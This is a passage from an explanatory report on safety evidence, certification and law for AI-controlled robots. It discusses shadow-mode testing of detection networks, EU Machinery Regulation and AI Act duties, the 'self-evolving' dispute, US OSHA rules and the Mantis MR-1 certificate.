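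Some evidence survives. Braking tests remain valid if the brakes, load and speed are unchanged, and so does the scanner's certificate. The company can also run the new network in *shadow mode*, in which it receives the live camera images while the old network stays in control. Wherever the two agree, the new network is exactly as right or wrong as the old one, so

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + rate of people only the new network misses

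Staff then have to examine only the disagreements. If the networks differ on one entry in 10,000, staff have 100 to check in a million entries. This reduces labelling but doesn't shorten the trial, because rare disagreements take as long to appear as rare failures. Nobody is exposed to the new network in the meantime. Shadow mode works much less well for a policy that drives the robot, because the new policy would have steered somewhere else and received different images.

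TR 5469 allows a robot to keep learning at work only at level D, where the AI can't affect a safety function. At every other level, it limits learning to development. The cup-sorting robot described earlier shows why this is prudent. Learning from corrections made it succeed more often but also take more wrong actions.

The company needs to know which version of the model made each decision so it can tell which evidence applies. For every action, Or recommends recording what the robot observed, what it proposed, which limits applied, what the safety layer decided, what fallback was available and which model versions were in use. After a near miss with a person, investigators could replay the scene with the old network and the new one. If only the new network misses the person, the company can quickly go back to the old version.

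Evidence can also become outdated while the network stays the same. For example, if a new supplier wraps pallets in reflective film, or the night shift switches off every other lamp to save power, the staged entries no longer represent conditions in the aisle. The warehouse robot's safety case lists normal lighting as part of its operating domain, so someone has to make sure that whoever controls the lamps knows this.

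## Standards, certification and law

The warehouse company's safety case has to satisfy buyers, insurers and inspectors, who will ask whether the robot meets the standard, whether it has a certificate and whether it is legal. These are separate questions. A *standard* is a published description of good practice, which a company can usually choose whether to follow. A *certificate* is an outside body's statement that it checked a product, or part of one, against specific requirements. A *legal duty* is mandatory. A robot can meet every relevant standard without having a certificate, and it can be illegal to sell even if it has several certificates.

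EU law sets broad safety requirements for machines. A *harmonised standard* is a standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal as a way to meet some of them. A manufacturer who follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, so authorities assume the machine meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who doesn't follow it must show without this presumption that the machine meets those requirements.

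### Maker, integrator and employer

Suppose a factory orders a robot cell that loads castings into a press. Three companies share the responsibility for its safety.

| | Robot maker | Integrator | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provides | The arm and its controller | The finished cell, with gripper, scanner and program | The workplace and the staff |
| Main robot standard | ISO 10218-1 | ISO 10218-2 | None that the law imposes |
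| Duty in the EU | Assess the arm and explain how to build it in safely | Show that the whole cell meets the law, and put the CE marking on it | Protect workers under national law |
| Duty under US federal safety law | No approval needed before sale | No approval needed before sale | Keep the workplace free of recognised hazards |

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, sets the duties of the maker and integrator in the EU. An arm without a gripper or a task is normally *partly completed machinery*, because it can't perform a specific application by itself. The integrator turns it into a machine and so legally becomes the *manufacturer*. A company that builds a machine for its own use is also a manufacturer. If a factory in the EU built its own soldering cell, as Neuromeka did in South Korea, it would have a manufacturer's duties.

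An employer can also become a manufacturer by changing a machine. Under the Regulation, a change is a *substantial modification* if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. For example, an employer might retrain the arm's policy so that the arm works faster. If the faster arm needs a second scanner, and connecting the scanner means altering the safety controls, the employer has substantially modified the cell. Türkiye's new machinery rules, published on 16 October 2026, likewise treat whoever makes such a modification as the manufacturer, according to Dünya's *Sanayi makinelerinde kurallar değişti*.

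This definition suits mechanical changes better than neural networks. If an update makes a network miss more people in dim light, the risk increases. But if the remedy is to retrain the network, and no new guard or protective device is necessary, the update isn't a substantial modification on a literal reading. Updates that the original manufacturer planned from the start don't count either, so it remains responsible for them.

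The Regulation excludes some physical AI. It doesn't cover aircraft, so an inspection drone needs approval under aviation rules. It also excludes machines built for temporary use in research laboratories, and machines for nuclear sites where compliance could undermine nuclear safety. A company may show a non-compliant humanoid at a trade fair if it posts a visible sign stating the non-compliance and protects the people watching.

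### When a robot needs an outside assessment

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing Directive 2006/42/EC with no transition period (Gowling WLG, *UK Machinery Legislation*, 2026). For most machines, including ordinary industrial robots, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment itself. For the six categories in Part A of Annex I, the manufacturer must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work.

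Four of the six categories are mechanical, including vehicle lifts and tools that drive fixings with explosive cartridges. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists the other two, which concern AI, as safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

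Both categories depend on what the AI does. In the warehouse example, the camera network that slows the robot for people behind pallets ensures a safety function, while a network that reads pallet labels doesn't. The policy that steers the robot doesn't either, as long as another component is responsible for stopping it. The law therefore requires an outside check of the camera network but lets the manufacturer assess the steering policy, even though that policy could make the robot hit someone. This makes sense only where the argument from a certified stop holds.

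In the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), notified bodies agreed that when a machine has a built-in learning system, they assess only that system and not the whole machine. This keeps the work manageable, but stopping in time depends on both the network and the brakes, and the manufacturer alone would judge whether they work together. A certificate is valid for at most five years. If the manufacturer retrains the network every month, it will go through 60 versions in that time, and the sheets don't specify which updates need a new examination.

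### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

Most neural networks in machines stop learning before installation. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether its two AI categories cover networks that no longer learn.

On the narrow reading, only systems that keep learning in use count. This fits the ordinary meaning of the words, since a frozen network doesn't change until somebody changes it. According to Gowling WLG, the Regulation also requires such machinery to stay within defined limits however its behaviour evolves during operation. That requirement would be odd for a model that can't change in use.

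The broad reading also covers frozen models. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the risk comes from how hard learned behaviour is to predict, not from when the learning took place. It explicitly includes pre-trained neural networks and policies frozen after reinforcement learning. Gowling WLG, a law firm, likewise concludes that any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions will need a notified body. Intertek sells assessment services and would gain business if its reading prevailed.

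Although the narrow reading fits the wording better, the Regulation's purpose supports the broad one. On the narrow reading, the two categories would consist almost entirely of products that keep learning in use while performing a safety function, which TR 5469 advises against. The Regulation's criteria for Part A include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risk of new technologies, and both also apply to a person detector that does not keep learning in use.

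The choice of reading matters most for networks built into a robot. Part B of Annex I includes devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these devices themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). No harmonised standard under the Regulation deals with AI yet, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes. A camera-based person detector sold separately would therefore probably need a notified body on either reading. If a robot maker builds the same frozen network into its own robot, only the broad reading clearly requires a notified body.

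The Commission is preparing a guide to the EU Machinery Regulation, with a subgroup working on AI-based safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group approved the first four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026. They cover seats and restraints, vibration, overhead power lines, and protection of control systems against corruption. The group drafting the guide had not yet fully agreed on the text about AI.

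Even a finished chapter would not be binding. When the expert group discussed an unclear rule on seat belts in April, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text whatever the guide said. The Commission could settle the matter more firmly by amending Annex I, which it can do by delegated act (a legal act that fills in or changes details of a law, under powers granted by that law). It could explicitly include frozen models or exclude them.

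Until then, wrongly relying on the narrow reading is the more serious mistake, because the manufacturer will have sold a machine without a mandatory assessment rather than paid for an unnecessary one. A small company may still struggle to afford an unnecessary assessment, especially if few notified bodies have the necessary expertise.

### Machinery and the AI Act

A second EU law, the AI Act, sets requirements for *high-risk* AI systems on matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A of the Act's Annex I. For products in that section, the Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product's own safety law, so a robot maker would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

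*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, moved machinery to Section B, so only a few articles of the AI Act now apply to machinery directly. The Commission must add the missing AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

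In the meantime, a machine's AI that follows harmonised standards written for the AI Act is presumed to conform with the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. This presumption is of little use for now, because those requirements are still to come and the standards were late, which is partly why the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Ahmadi and Haas, of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advised in May 2026 that until harmonised standards exist, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and consider the state of science and technology.

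Supporters of the change argue that applying two sets of rules to one machine wastes effort. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one conformity assessment for an AI safety component under the AI Act and another for the complete machine. Ahmadi and Haas also describe the change as a simplification that keeps an equivalent level of protection. EUROGIP is more cautious and says the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

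Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues against it. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake doesn't engage. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The article objects that machinery has no equivalent AI rules until August 2028, and that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

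The objection about the gap is only partly convincing. The same law postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, so a forklift sold in 2027 would have escaped them even if machinery had stayed in Section A. Moving machinery out of Section A weakens protection only if the delegated acts are late or require less than the AI Act. That could happen, because the Act's rules will apply automatically to products in Section A, whereas the Commission still has to write and adopt the rules for machinery.

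The article also warns that a narrower definition of "safety component" could leave out AI-supported braking. Under the amended AI Act, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and systems meant solely for user assistance or automation don't qualify. A manufacturer might therefore describe a braking system as driver assistance to keep it outside the definition. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people, which should still cover a brake that people depend on.

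The dispute over frozen models also affects which AI safety components count as high-risk, because a component is high-risk only if the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. On the narrow reading of "self-evolving", a frozen detector built into an ordinary robot might therefore need no notified body and also be exempt from the new AI requirements in 2028. The Commission will have to settle what the term means first if it wants the delegated acts to cover the networks that factories use.

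Under one part of the change, member states may now allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery before sale, if they first set detailed rules for such tests and notify the Commission. These tests could give manufacturers evidence that is hard to get outside a working factory, but they would expose the workers there to a robot that hasn't yet passed its assessment.

### ISO 10218 under the old law and the new one

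The Commission listed the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions. The listing is under the old Directive, which stops applying about four and a half months later.

The Commission has to list each standard again under the Regulation for the status to carry over, and in April it was reviewing about 670 of them. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report from the European construction equipment industry's association, says that the Commission wants to keep the vast majority. Where a standard doesn't fully cover the new requirements, for example on AI-based safety functions or autonomous behaviour, the Commission plans to list it with restrictions. It expected to publish the first batch in the third quarter of 2026, but IBF Solutions' account of 18 September still mentions only the listing under the Directive.

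The table shows what this means for the same robot on three dates, assuming that it contains a high-risk AI system.

| Sold in | Machinery law | Requirements for high-risk AI | Presumption of conformity from ISO 10218:2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Directive 2006/42/EC | None in force | Yes, for what the standard covers |
| March 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Delegated acts may not apply yet | Only if listed again, perhaps with restrictions |
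| September 2028 | Machinery Regulation, as amended | Delegated acts should apply | Only if listed again, perhaps with restrictions |

If the Commission hasn't relisted the standard by January, an integrator can still use it but will have to show, for each requirement, why following the standard is enough. For emergency stops and speed limits, this would mostly mean extra paperwork. Even a renewed listing may not help much with a learned person detector, because a restriction could exclude the detector from it.

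Standards and law could also conflict over robots that work without fences. ISO is revising ISO 12100, the basic standard for assessing machine risks, and the draft allows other solutions where fixed or interlocked guards are not practical. France told the expert group that this appears incompatible with the Regulation, which in its view requires physical barriers. Some participants replied that guards should not be the only lawful solution. The group agreed that the draft needs to fit the Regulation better, but the minutes record no decision on how.

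### The United States

US federal law focuses on the workplace and does not require industrial robots to be approved before sale. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, regulates employers. It has no rule specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and locking out their power during maintenance. It can also use the *general duty clause* of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

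The US robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is the national version of ISO 10218:2025. It is voluntary, but if it describes a hazard and a practical remedy, OSHA can use it after an accident as evidence that the industry recognised the hazard and that the employer could have addressed it.

The lack of a robot rule was probably not the main problem in the accidents on record, because many of the deaths in Layne's count happened during maintenance, which the general lockout rule already addresses. Robots that run learned policies are a harder case because the general duty clause covers only recognised hazards. If a policy reacts dangerously to a new kind of packaging, an employer can plausibly say that no one knew about the hazard until a worker got hurt. A requirement to assess robots before sale, as in the EU, at least makes manufacturers look for such hazards, although they may not find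 them.

### What the Mantis certificate covers

Mantis Robotics announced in its press release of 24 February, *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), that SGS Fimko had certified the MR-1, the fast arm that works without a fence, to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. SGS Fimko is the Finnish subsidiary of the testing and certification group SGS. The company says the arm has 47 safety functions, all at PL d.

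This is useful information about the arm, but the release doesn't list the 47 functions. The number means little by itself, since one function that detects people reliably is worth more than several that monitor joint speeds. The release also doesn't give the edition of ISO 10218-1 that SGS Fimko used. A buyer in the EU would want to know this, because as of February the Commission had not yet listed the 2025 edition.

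The certification also doesn't cover the finished cell, which the integrator still has to assess. At its top speed of 10 metres per second, the arm would travel a metre during a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, which is more than its reach of 0.9 metres. It therefore has to slow down well before a person gets within reach. The release says that the arm adjusts its speed when it detects moving objects, but gives no reaction time, stopping distance or smallest detectable object, all of which an integrator needs to calculate a separation distance.

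The release advertises "Physical AI" without specifying whether a trained network helps detect people. For arms sold in the EU from 20 January 2027, this could determine whether Mantis needs a notified body. The AI categories in Annex I don't apply if the detection uses ordinary range measurements and fixed rules, but the arm falls under the disputed wording if the detection uses a frozen network.

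The release also doesn't claim that SGS Fimko examined any learned task behaviour. A customer could connect a policy that picks mixed parts out of a bin, and the arm's safety functions would keep their PL d rating whatever the policy did. If the policy might make the arm pick up a sharp offcut and swing it towards someone, the integrator needs evidence about that hazard beyond the arm's certificate.
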